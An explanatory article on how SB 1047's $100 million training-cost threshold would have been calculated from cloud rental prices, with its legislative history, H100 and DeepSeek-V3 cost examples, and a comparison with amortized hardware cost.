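# SB 1047's cloud-price method for the $100 million training-cost threshold

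## What the cost test said and why it was added to the compute threshold

SB 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of very large AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced it in February 2024. It targeted what it called critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage. Before training a large enough model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, and could not have released it if the risk was unreasonable. The developer would also have had to report safety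 incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours and, from 2026, have an outside auditor check its compliance every year. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May and the Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on 28 August, according to FastDemocracy's legislative record, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

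SB 1047's duties applied only to developers of "covered models". In the final text, a newly trained model was covered only if it met both a compute threshold and a cost test.

The compute threshold applies to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs improve, and each adjustment takes a great many multiplications and additions. One such operation on decimal numbers is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The bill set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. This total is easy to confuse with a speed, partly because the bill also defined a "computing cluster" as machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with exactly that capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half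 days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real runs take longer because chips in practice fall well short of their maximum.

### The definition, phrase by phrase

The enrolled text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) is the version that the legislature passed. Until 2027, it covered a newly trained model if the training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing power was worth more than $100 million.

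The operations could be "integer or floating-point", so a developer could not avoid the threshold by doing part of the training in integer (whole-number) arithmetic. The total had to exceed 10^26 operations.

The next phrase is "the cost of which exceeds" $100 million. Grammatically, "which" refers to the quantity of computing power, so the test covered the cost of the computation rather than the cost of the whole project. It is not immediately clear which expenses count toward that cost.

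The price had to come from the "average market prices of cloud compute". Cloud compute is computing power that a company rents from a provider, usually by the hour, instead of buying its own machines. This phrase separates the cost test from an ordinary look at the developer's books. A company that trained on its own chips had to value the run as though it had rented them, and a company with a large discount had to ignore the discount. (The bill used market prices in the same way to cap its fines.)

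The test used cloud prices at "the start of training". A large run can last for months, and prices can change in that time. The developer's duties began before training did, so a price taken at the end of the run would have come too late to determine whether those duties applied.

Finally, the cost was to be "as reasonably assessed by the developer", which left the calculation to the developer. The definition did not name a price index or an official to approve the figure, and it did not say what made an assessment reasonable. A company that put its training run just under the threshold, at $97 million for example, would have been wise to keep records of the price quotations it used.

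The dollar figure was to rise each year from 1 January 2026 with the California Consumer Price Index, rounded to the nearest $100. With inflation of 3 percent, $100 million would have become $103 million after one adjustment. The index measures what households pay for goods and services, not the price of computing.

Four invented models show how the two conditions worked together. They began training at different dates and so faced different cloud prices.

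| Model | Operations | Value at average cloud prices | What the developer paid | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 2 × 10^26 | $170 million | $60 million | Yes |
| Birch | 1.4 × 10^26 | $90 million | $130 million | No, it fails the cost test |
| Cedar | 8 × 10^25 | $120 million | $120 million | No, it fails the compute threshold |
| Dogwood | 2 × 10^25 | $15 million | $15 million | No, it fails both |

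Birch's developer overpaid and escaped; Alder's got a bargain and did not.

### How the dollar figure entered the bill

The bill had no cost test for its first four months. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 2 April, describes two ways a model could be covered. Either its training used more than 10^26 operations, or its developer could reasonably expect similar performance from it on common benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability.

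The benchmark route was meant to address a known weakness of counting operations. As training methods improve, a later developer can reach the same ability with less compute, and a fixed count will miss the resulting model. But critics feared that the "similar or greater performance" language would catch smaller and smaller models over time, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. They also expected many models to pass 10^26 operations in the near future.

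In an open letter of 20 May 2024, Wiener (2024) promised the AI community a town hall in the coming weeks. According to Transformer's *Wiener*, a news report on that event, the senator announced there that a covered model would soon have to cost at least $100 million to train as well as exceed 10^26 operations. The amendments of 5 June added the cost requirement to the bill and removed benchmark performance as another way for a model to be covered.

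Mowshowitz (2024), in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, compared the old and new wording and called the change "The Big Flip", because an "or" had become an "and". The old text covered developers who met either of two conditions, while the new text covered only those who met both. Mowshowitz also expected falling compute prices to make the dollar figure the deciding condition. A commenter named Akash preferred "mildly weakened", because dangerous abilities should appear first in the most expensive models, and the bill still covered the companies building those (Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic). That seems right for the short run but, as Akash also pointed out, it is less reassuring once a model with the same abilities costs less than $100 million.

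The June wording used compute prices "at the time of training". Two weeks later, the wording specified prices at the start of training, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 18 June. The next set of amendments followed on 20 June.

The rule for fine-tuning took longer to settle. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data, usually with a small fraction of the original effort. The bill had to define when the person doing this becomes responsible for the result. Under the 5 June amendment, anyone who used more than 25 percent of the original model's training compute had made a new model rather than a derivative. Fine-tuners needed to know the original model's training compute to apply this rule, so the amendment also required developers to pass on enough information to calculate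 it. By the 18 June hearing, a fixed number had replaced the proportion. Fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations now produced a new covered model, with its own developer and duties.

That number had no dollar figure attached until August. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024), summarising the 3 July text, describes a threshold measured only in operations. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, listed a "permanent fine-tuning threshold" of $10 million among the changes that Wiener had agreed to (Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*). The Assembly's appropriations committee passed the bill as amended on 15 August, and the new text followed on 19 August. The 22 August version already has the fine-tuning test exactly as the legislature passed it, which requires at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing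 more than $10 million at the average cloud price when fine-tuning starts.

### The reasons on record

Senator Scott Wiener's press release announcing the bill, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development*, stated that any system trained with 10^26 operations "would cost over $100,000,000 to train" and would be much more powerful than any then in existence. If so, the cost test added in June excluded nobody whom the compute threshold had not already excluded. The claim was roughly right, but the margin was small. Mowshowitz cites a back-of-the-envelope estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, or about $110 million on rented A100s, an older type of chip.

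The bill included the $100 million figure mostly to reassure people that it would not apply to startups. "We're not looking to cover startups," Wiener told the town hall, as Transformer reported, and Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, another sponsor, spoke of "a very narrow group of developers". An operation count means little to founders who have never had to think about one, but they can tell whether they have $100 million.

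Wiener gave the fullest account of the reason for the $100 million requirement in a letter of 1 July to the startup incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), both of which had campaigned against the bill. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) explained that the requirement was meant to avoid covering startups by accident. Wiener wrote, imprecisely, that a developer would need to "spend at least $100 million", whereas the bill used the market value of the computing power, regardless of what anyone had spent.

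The same letter justifies the compute threshold differently. Y Combinator had complained that 10^26 might be a poor guide to the abilities of future models. Wiener replied that the number was a clear way to exclude models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. No publicly released model had yet used that much compute, he wrote, and developers had tested the existing ones for dangerous capabilities. The number also matched the one in President Biden's executive order on AI.

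The bill used compute as a proxy for what a model might be able to do and training cost as a proxy for what its developer could afford. Wiener sometimes blurred the two. In his August letter to a member of Congress, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the $100 million figure both spares most developers and identifies the systems with the greatest potential for harm. The bill itself separates the two purposes more clearly. From 2027, a state body, the Government Operations Agency, was to update the compute thresholds every year, taking into account how much compute had been used for models identified as likely to cause critical harm. The agency could not change the dollar figures, so only the legislature could alter the protection for small developers. Lawyers at Inside Global Tech read the arrangement the same way, describing the financial threshold as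 designed to exclude small companies' models.

The cost test was a crude measure of a developer's resources because it was based on the cost of training each model, not on the company's wealth. One of the world's richest firms could have trained a model with $80 million of compute and had no duties under the bill, while a young company that spent all its money on a single $110 million run could have had all of them.

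### The objection that startups routinely spend this much

In *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a reply dated 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless at current rates of technological development" and asserted that even early-stage AI startups have training costs that "routinely exceed" it. Its evidence was that many AI startups, including several in its portfolio, had received well over $100 million from investors to pay for training.

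The amount a company has raised does not show that any one of its training runs would cost more than $100 million in computing. Investors' money also pays for salaries, rent, data and serving customers, and the part spent on training is spread over experiments, failed attempts and successive models. For example, a startup that raises $150 million and spends 60 percent of it on computing has spent $90 million, which is below the threshold even before it is divided among separate models. A run costing more than $100 million would still have had to exceed 10^26 operations to be covered.

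Andreessen Horowitz's letter suggests that most startups were far below the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. In it, the firm named three models as having used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, which is less than a third of the threshold: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and, probably, OpenAI's GPT-4. It named no startup with a run above 10^26.

The bill rightly had no exemption for startups as such. Wiener's statement that startups were not covered was a prediction about how much they would spend. A new company with enough money to train a covered model would have had the same duties as Google. Mowshowitz had little patience with anyone who planned to spend $100 million on compute and still wanted to be treated as the little guy, and it is hard to disagree.

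The letter also predicted that progress would soon bring many more companies under the bill. It noted that training compute was growing about fourfold a year and recalled the export controls of the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" slower than a modern phone. This is a good argument against a threshold that counts only operations. It is much weaker against one that also has a price condition, which the old export controls lacked, because a computation that becomes cheap enough for everyone no longer costs $100 million.

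Andreessen Horowitz was right, however, that the bill as it stood on 2 August applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". Anyone who used 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model became the developer of a new one, however little the operations cost. As computing got cheaper, this could have included a startup building on someone else's open model. The firm also worried that regulators would be free to change the thresholds after 2027. For original training that fear was exaggerated, since the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had pointed out in June that only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold. But fine-tuning had no cost threshold, so regulators could have lowered the operation count without limit.

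Other parts of the complaint are mistaken. The 3 × 10^25 line applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered, but the three models the letter counted against it were trained from scratch. The duties at issue fell on "developers", and by June the bill already defined a developer as someone who had trained a covered model or had done enough fine-tuning to create one. The firm was therefore wrong to claim that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the law. The category of "covered model derivatives" did not change this, because it mainly extended the original developer's responsibility to copies of its model.

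The August amendments closed this gap two weeks after the firm's letter. Calvin explained that someone who used less than $10 million of compute to fine-tune a covered model was not a developer and had no obligations. No agency could change the $10 million figure. If an open model had passed through several hands, only a person's own fine-tuning counted towards the threshold, not what others had done before. At mid-2024 prices, the cost condition would have made little difference. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations cost $30 million, three times the new limit. The condition would have begun to exclude people only after prices had fallen by two thirds or the agency had lowered the operation threshold.

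The late addition left some drafting problems in the bill's final text. The inflation clause still adjusts "the dollar amount" in the singular, although the definition of a covered model now contained two. The $10 million figure also appears in the definition of a derivative, which has no inflation clause, so the two $10 million figures could have differed from 2026 on. The derivative definition also covers a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the bill treats a copy fine-tuned for $1 million as neither a covered model nor a derivative of one, which the drafters probably did not intend.

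## How a developer would calculate the cost from cloud prices

SB 1047 put a dollar limit on a quantity of arithmetic, but cloud companies do not sell arithmetic by the operation. They rent out chips by the hour. To apply the cost test, a developer would have had to convert operations into chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) and multiply by a rental price:

chip-hours = operations ÷ (peak operations per second × utilization × 3,600)

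cost = chip-hours × average rental price per chip-hour

The peak is the chip's theoretical maximum speed. Utilization is the share of that speed a training run achieves, which is below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours. The bill did not prescribe these formulas, but they follow from how the market sets prices. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) also multiply chip-hours by a rental price to estimate what past models would have cost to train in the cloud.

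### The cost of 10^26 operations on H100 chips

NVIDIA's H100 is a natural choice for a mid-2024 example because many developers were then using it for large training runs. NVIDIA lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations per second for the SXM version in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. That figure assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. Ordinary training generally cannot use sparsity, and NVIDIA (2024) states in a datasheet for the chip that speeds are half as high without it, so the right peak is about 989 trillion. Lockwood, whose technical notes on the H100 list both speeds, gives 989.4 trillion.

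This mistake is easy to make and would halve the calculated cost. Clark (2024) makes the same correction in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* and complains that the datasheet is little help: "you just have to know!"

With 40 percent utilization, which is also Clark's assumption, the calculation runs as follows:

1. 989 trillion × 0.40 gives about 396 trillion operations per second.
2. Multiplying by 3,600 gives about 1.42 × 10^18 operations per chip-hour.
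3. Dividing 10^26 by that number gives about 70 million chip-hours.
4. Dividing $100 million by 70 million chip-hours gives about $1.42 per chip-hour.

The last figure, $1.42 an hour, is the price above which a run of 10^26 operations costs more than $100 million.

Rental prices in mid-2024 were mostly well above that. The semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis publishes a price history alongside its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, and Eugene Cheah, a co-founder of the AI hosting company Featherless.AI, described the market that autumn in *$2 H100s*. The table applies the prices they report to the 70 million chip-hours.

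| Type of H100 price | Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis composite index, second quarter | $4.77 | $335 million |
| On-demand rental, second quarter | $3.90 | $274 million |
| Large clusters, according to Cheah | $2.90 or more | $204 million or more |
| One-year contract, second quarter | $2.20 to $2.50 | $154 million to $175 million |
| Small, short rentals at auction, August | $1 to $2 | $70 million to $140 million |

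SemiAnalysis' prices for the third quarter were 2 to 12 percent lower, depending on the type of rental. Only the cheapest auction prices were below the break-even price, and those auctions were for small numbers of chips for days or weeks. A developer would need about 32,500 chips running continuously to complete 70 million chip-hours in 90 days. So in mid-2024, a run like this one that met the compute threshold would also have met the cost threshold.

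### What happens when the assumptions change

Clark estimated only $69 million for the same 10^26 operations, which made it seem uncertain whether such a run would pass the $100 million threshold. Most of the gap comes from Clark's assumption of 8-bit arithmetic, which stores each number with less precision and doubles the H100's peak to about 1,979 trillion operations per second. The bill counted every operation equally, whatever its precision, so a developer could halve the cost of a run by moving from 16-bit to 8-bit training without reducing its operation count.

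The next table uses an H100 price of $2.35 an hour, the middle of the one-year contract range for the second quarter. The last row uses Clark's figures for the older A100, at $0.80 an hour.

| Chip and arithmetic | Utilization | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Break-even price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 30% | 94 million | $1.07 | $220 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 70 million | $1.42 | $165 million |
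| H100, 16-bit | 50% | 56 million | $1.78 | $132 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 30% | 47 million | $2.14 | $110 million |
| H100, 8-bit | 40% | 35 million | $2.85 | $82 million |
| A100, 16-bit | 60% | 148 million | $0.67 | $119 million |

A less efficient developer needs more chip-hours for the same operations, which raises the calculated cost of the run. For 8-bit training, efficiency could determine whether the run passes $100 million, since it does at 30 percent utilization but not at 40 percent. This is an odd result for a safety law, though it would be unusual for a developer to be just over the compute threshold.

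The cost in the A100 row depends heavily on the assumed 60 percent utilization, which Clark labels "anecdata". At 40 percent, training would take about 223 million chip-hours and the cost would rise to $178 million.

### DeepSeek-V3, a published example

The Chinese company DeepSeek published a calculation of this kind three months after the veto. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training the company's language model at $5.576 million. DeepSeek had used its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. It based the calculation on an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, not on what the cluster had cost.

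| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training (later training to make it more useful) | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's figures are consistent with each other. The company reports 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, and the model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives 2,664,000 chip-hours. On 2,048 chips, that takes about 54 days, which fits the company's "less than two months".

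The $5.6 million total covers only what DeepSeek calls the official training of V3, so it is not the full cost of developing the model. It leaves out earlier research and the experiments that tested designs and data. It presumably also leaves out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a separate model whose reasoning DeepSeek used in V3's post-training.

V3 used far too little training compute to be covered by SB 1047. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute by multiplying a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) by the number of training tokens and then by six. V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so the rule gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 3 percent of the compute threshold.

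The hourly price is less certain than the number of chip-hours. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to independently estimate about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3, within about 10 percent of DeepSeek's own count. But its cost estimate of $2.9 million is roughly half of DeepSeek's, because it implies a price of about $1.16 an hour instead of $2. DeepSeek gave no source for its $2 price, although SemiAnalysis' range for one-year H100 contracts in that quarter was $1.90 to $2.10. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists about 1.376 million H100 hours and $2.75 million for an open model called Olmo 3.1, which also works out to about $2 an hour. Under SB 1047, a developer would have needed some evidence that $2 was the market average.

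DeepSeek's report also casts doubt on the cheap 8-bit run. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic, yet the rule of thumb implies that each chip performed only about 343 trillion operations per second, which is about 35 percent of the 16-bit peak or 17 percent of the 8-bit peak. The true rate was somewhat higher because the rule leaves out some operations. At the implied rate, 10^26 operations would take about 81 million chip-hours and cost $162 million at $2 an hour, more than twice Clark's estimate. A developer who wanted to claim 40 percent utilization in 8-bit arithmetic should have had measurements to support it.

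### Which price is the average market price

SB 1047 called for "average market prices of cloud compute" but did not specify which market. On-demand customers rent by the hour and can stop at any time. Reserved customers commit to months or years and pay less. Spot customers rent spare capacity, which the provider can usually reclaim at short notice. In the second quarter of 2024, the composite index was about twice the one-year contract price. An 8-bit run at 40 percent utilization would therefore have cost $82 million at the contract price in the table above and $167 million at the index price.

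The word "market" suggests the prices that buyers actually pay, which for large runs are mostly contract prices. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) explains that most rental business takes place under privately negotiated contracts of six months or longer. Posted on-demand prices can stay the same for long periods while contract prices change. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud providers for quotations and found that actual prices could be substantially lower than the public ones. They chose the three-year commitment price as the closest to what a developer would pay, even for a shorter rental.

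The one advantage of on-demand prices is that anybody can look them up. A developer who used them would probably have overstated its costs and so accepted duties it might have avoided, and no regulator would have objected. The disputes would have been about low prices, such as an auction price for a few dozen chips. That is a kind of market price, but nobody could have rented 32,500 chips at auction.

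The bill did not specify how to average prices. SemiAnalysis reduces each provider's prices to one figure an hour and gives the largest cloud companies more weight than small ones. It also rejects implausible jumps and reuses old prices for a limited time when new ones are missing. These choices are sensible, but a developer could reasonably have made others, such as taking a simple average of ten quotations. The bill also did not limit the average to data centers in California, and a company that could train anywhere had little reason to do so.

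It is also unclear whether the developer had to price the chip it used, but that is the more workable reading. Cloud providers quote prices for particular chips, and converting an hourly price into a price per operation requires knowing the chip's speed. One could instead argue for an average price per operation across the whole cloud market, because the bill measured computing power in operations. If nobody rented out the developer's chip, the developer would have needed a substitute. Cottier and colleagues use the price of similar hardware in such cases.

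The phrase "reasonably assessed" would have allowed a good deal of this variety, but I don't think it would have allowed a developer to choose the most convenient number at every step. By combining an untested utilization figure with an auction price, a developer could have lowered the calculated cost of an 8-bit run to $53 million (35 million chip-hours at $1.50). A one-year contract price for the actual chip, with utilization taken from the developer's own tests, would have been much easier to defend.

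### Which computation counts

Anjney Midha, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that nobody knew what belonged in the $100 million. In an interview published on 19 June 2024, Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, asked whether the total included:

- buying data;
- researchers' salaries;
- earlier training runs;
- human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers to improve it;
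- the cost of the base model, when a developer fine-tunes someone else's.

The bill's wording already answered most of this. The 5 June amendments, which *SB 1047 Is Weakened* reproduces, referred to "the cost of that quantity of computing power". That wording excludes data, salaries and payments to the people who rate answers. It covers the computation that adjusts the model in response to their ratings, and a careful developer would have included that, as DeepSeek did with post-training. The day before Midha's interview appeared, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had also described the threshold as $100 million "in computing power to train". Midha had some excuse, because the committee's summary of the fines used a broader measure, the cost of developing the model "excluding labor".

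It is less clear whether earlier runs count. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final run alone, with a median of 2.2. If all of it counted, a final run of 5 × 10^25 operations could have passed the compute threshold. But the bill covered a model "trained using" a certain quantity of computing power, and an experiment trains a different model, usually a smaller one that the developer throws away. A failed run also trains a different model if the developer abandons it and starts again from scratch.

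A run that goes wrong halfway is harder to classify. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, and after a fault they can return to an earlier copy and repeat the work. The lost work isn't part of the finished model, but the developer did it to train that model. Clark adds 50 percent for bugs and other trouble, which raises the 8-bit estimate from $69 million to $104 million. DeepSeek never had to go back to an earlier copy, so the question didn't arise. Counting the repeated work would have been safer.

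The cost of a base model did not count towards the fine-tuning thresholds. But those thresholds applied only to models that were already covered, which left a gap. Suppose one company trains an open model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another continues its training with 5 × 10^25. Together they used more than 10^26 operations, but neither company performed that many alone, so probably neither would have counted as a developer.

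### Forecasting the cost before training

A developer had to make this calculation in advance, because the first duties applied before training began. Developers can use the rule of thumb to forecast the number of operations because they choose the model's size and the amount of training text beforehand. A model that uses one trillion parameters for every token and trains on 17 trillion tokens needs about 1.02 × 10^26 operations. Developers can estimate utilization from short trial runs.

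However, a developer might plan for 9 × 10^25 operations, see that the model was still improving and continue to 1.1 × 10^26. The model would then meet the compute threshold after the time for the pre-training duties had passed. The bill had no special rule for this, so a developer planning a run near the threshold would have been wise to leave a margin or comply from the start.

Long runs posed less of a problem because the price stayed fixed from the start. The final text, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), instead based fines on average prices "at the time of training". For the $165 million run, the maximum fine would have been about $16.5 million for a first violation and $49.5 million for a later one, or somewhat less if prices fell during the run.

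### Whether regulators would have needed the company's accounts

Organizations and individuals opposed to the bill argued in R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* that the cost of a training run is not always easy to state. They also predicted that the Frontier Model Division, a regulator that earlier versions of the bill would have created, would have an incentive to investigate companies' "finances and other records" for hidden covered models.

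They were right that the dollar figure was uncertain by a factor of two or more, but a developer only needed to know whether it exceeded $100 million. For 16-bit training on H100s at 40 percent utilization, the answer was the same at every mid-2024 price that could have applied to a large cluster. The uncertainty mattered for efficient 8-bit runs just above 10^26 operations, and it would have mattered more as prices fell.

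The worry about finances is weaker because the bill used outside prices, which made a company's own accounts mostly irrelevant to the test. Mowshowitz welcomed the use of outside prices for fines as protection against "Hollywood Accounting", the film industry's habit of arranging costs to its own advantage. An investigator would instead have wanted technical records showing which chips the company used, for how long and how efficiently. Companies guard those closely too, so the coalition's concern about "other records" was reasonable.

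In June, the bill's list of tasks for the Division included reviewing developers' certifications and advising the Attorney General on possible violations, but not auditing finances. The final bill dropped the Division and left enforcement to lawsuits, mainly by the Attorney General. A developer below the thresholds would have had nothing to file, so the Attorney General would have needed a reason other than a filing to suspect it.

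Cloud providers' records could have helped check a developer's cost estimate. The bill required the operator of a large computing cluster to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model and assess whether the customer intended to train one. The operator also had to keep records for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request. A company training on its own chips would have had no outside provider keeping such records, so a false estimate might have come to light only if an employee reported it.

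## How the cloud-price figure differs from amortized hardware cost

A company that trains on its own chips buys the hardware once, uses it for one model after another, and still owns it when a run ends, but SB 1047 would have priced the run at cloud rental rates. Cottier and colleagues, of Epoch AI and Stanford University, therefore prefer to estimate amortized hardware cost, the share of the hardware's value that a training run uses up. This figure is usually much lower than the cloud-price figure, and some runs that exceed $100 million at cloud prices fall below it when measured by amortized cost.

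### How amortization works

The calculation starts from the acquisition cost per chip, which includes a good deal besides the chip. Cottier and colleagues add the rest of the server, which on average multiplies the price of a bare chip by 1.64. They then add the network between servers, which they put at 19 percent of the cluster's total cost. The next step is to estimate what the hardware is still worth when training begins:

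V = P × 10^(−r × t)

The run then bears the value that the chips lose while it is using them:

amortized hardware cost ≈ V × (H ÷ 8,760) × r × ln 10

- P is the acquisition cost per chip, with its share of the server and network.
- t is the time in years between the chip becoming available and the start of training.
- r is the depreciation rate, 0.14 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year.
- V is the value per chip at the start of training.
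- H is the number of chip-hours, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.
- ln 10, about 2.303, converts the rate from powers of ten into an ordinary yearly rate of about 32 percent.

The depreciation rate reflects how quickly new chips offer more computing per dollar, not how quickly old ones break. In this model, hardware is worth 72 percent of its original price after one year and 52 percent after two. The second formula assumes that value falls in a straight line during the run, which is accurate enough for a run of a few months.

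The run of 10^26 operations on H100s needed about 70 million chip-hours. If each chip cost $40,000, including server and network, a new chip loses about $1.47 of value an hour, so the run costs $103 million. A year later, each chip is worth about $29,000 and loses $1.07 an hour, so the run costs $75 million.

The $40,000 is an assumption, but a plausible one for the period when companies were racing to build the first clusters of 100,000 chips. SemiAnalysis put the servers for such a cluster at more than $4 billion, or about $40,000 a chip. Prices later fell. In *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*, Patel and Nishball (2025) reported that an eight-chip H100 server cost about $190,000, or $250,000 ($31,250 a chip) after a large cloud company added storage, networking and other items.

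Electricity is an additional cost. For another H100 run, Epoch AI assumed that each chip draws up to 700 watts, that the surrounding hardware roughly doubles this, that cooling and power conversion add 20 percent, and that average power use is three quarters of the peak. On those assumptions, 70 million chip-hours would use about 90 gigawatt-hours of electricity, which would cost $7 million to $18 million at Epoch AI's range of 8 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

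| Acquisition cost per chip | Age at start | Hardware cost per chip-hour | Hardware cost of the run | With electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | New | $1.47 | $103 million | $111–121 million |
| $40,000 | One year | $1.07 | $75 million | $82–93 million |
| $31,250 | New | $1.15 | $81 million | $88–99 million |
| $31,250 | One year | $0.83 | $58 million | $66–76 million |

The same run cost $165 million at the mid-2024 contract price of $2.35 an hour. Its amortized hardware cost exceeds $100 million only if the hardware is new and bought at the higher price of $40,000. Even that cost would be lower under Cottier and colleagues' method, which counts a chip's age from when that chip model goes on sale, not from when a company buys it. The H100 was about a year and a half old by mid-2024, which would bring the $40,000 case down to a little over $60 million before electricity.

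Patel and Nishball use a broader measure that includes operating costs but not a cloud provider's profit, and arrive at $1.42 per chip-hour. At that price, the cost of the example run happens to fall almost exactly at the $100 million threshold.

### Why cloud prices usually come out higher

Cottier and colleagues applied amortization to 41 frontier models, defined as models among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. They had enough data to apply cloud prices to 36. Costs grew at nearly the same rate under both methods, 2.4 times a year by amortization and 2.5 times by cloud prices, but the cloud figures were about twice as high on average. The choice of method therefore hardly matters for studying the trend, but it can determine whether a model crosses a fixed dollar threshold in law.

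A cloud provider's price has to cover electricity, networking, staff, the hours when nobody rents the chips, and a profit. A developer that owns its chips doesn't pay a provider's profit and can keep the chips in use. Some developers that rent also pay less than the public price, through private agreements or a partnership with a cloud company, as OpenAI had with Microsoft. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) warn, in a summary of the first version of *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, that cloud prices overestimate the cost of many frontier models because the developers often own the hardware.

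But part of the gap reflects real costs to owners, because the amortized figure leaves out the data center building, its staff, maintenance, and interest on any loan used to buy the hardware. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers make up 60 percent of the total cost of owning a large AI data center. An owner's true cost probably lies between the two estimates.

The two-to-one ratio is also an average over past models, and it depends on the rental market. Cheah calculated in 2024 that anyone who bought a new H100 and rented it out for less than $1.65 an hour should expect to lose money. When there are too many chips for rent, prices can fall to near the owner's cost or below it. Epoch AI got the same cost from both methods for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. It estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, whether calculated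 from rental prices of about $1.90 to $2.20 an hour or from depreciation and electricity.

The two figures can diverge again when chips are scarce. CloudZero, a vendor whose figures should be treated with some caution, gives a median H100 rental price of $3.25 an hour for September 2026 and a secondary-market price of $25,000 to $35,000 per card. By then, the study's formula would have valued a $40,000 share of an H100 cluster at about $12,000. A fixed depreciation rate is inaccurate when a shortage keeps old chips expensive, so applying it without adjustment in 2026 would have underestimated the cost of a training run.

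### The same model on both sides of $100 million

The best-known cloud-price estimates come from Stanford HAI's yearly surveys of AI, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* and the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. Cottier and Rahman led the work on both the 2024 figures and the amortization study, so the differences below do not come from separate teams using separate data. The amortized costs and operation counts come from an Epoch AI table.

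| Model | Developer | Operations | Amortized cost | Cloud-price estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | $78 million |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 5.0 × 10^25 | $30 million | $191 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 3.8 × 10^25 | $50 million | $170 million |
| Grok-2 | xAI | 3.0 × 10^25 | $30 million | $107 million |

GPT-4's training cost is below $100 million by either method. The other three models' costs are below $100 million by amortization but above it by cloud prices. The choice of method would not have affected coverage under SB 1047, because all four models used half the compute threshold or less.

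Gemini Ultra has the widest gap between cloud price and amortized cost because Google trained it on its own TPUs, chips that it rents out but does not sell. TPUs therefore have no purchase price, so Cottier and colleagues estimated what one costs Google. For the TPU v4, they got about $2,200 from manufacturing costs and about $12,100 from the price of comparable chips, and chose a middle value of roughly $5,200. They regard amortized estimates for TPU models as uncertain by a factor of five, which gives a range of $6 million to $150 million for Gemini Ultra. For models trained on ordinary GPUs, such as GPT-4, the range is 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, or $12 million to $160 million. Both ranges extend above $100 million, so either model could have exceeded the threshold even by the amortized method.

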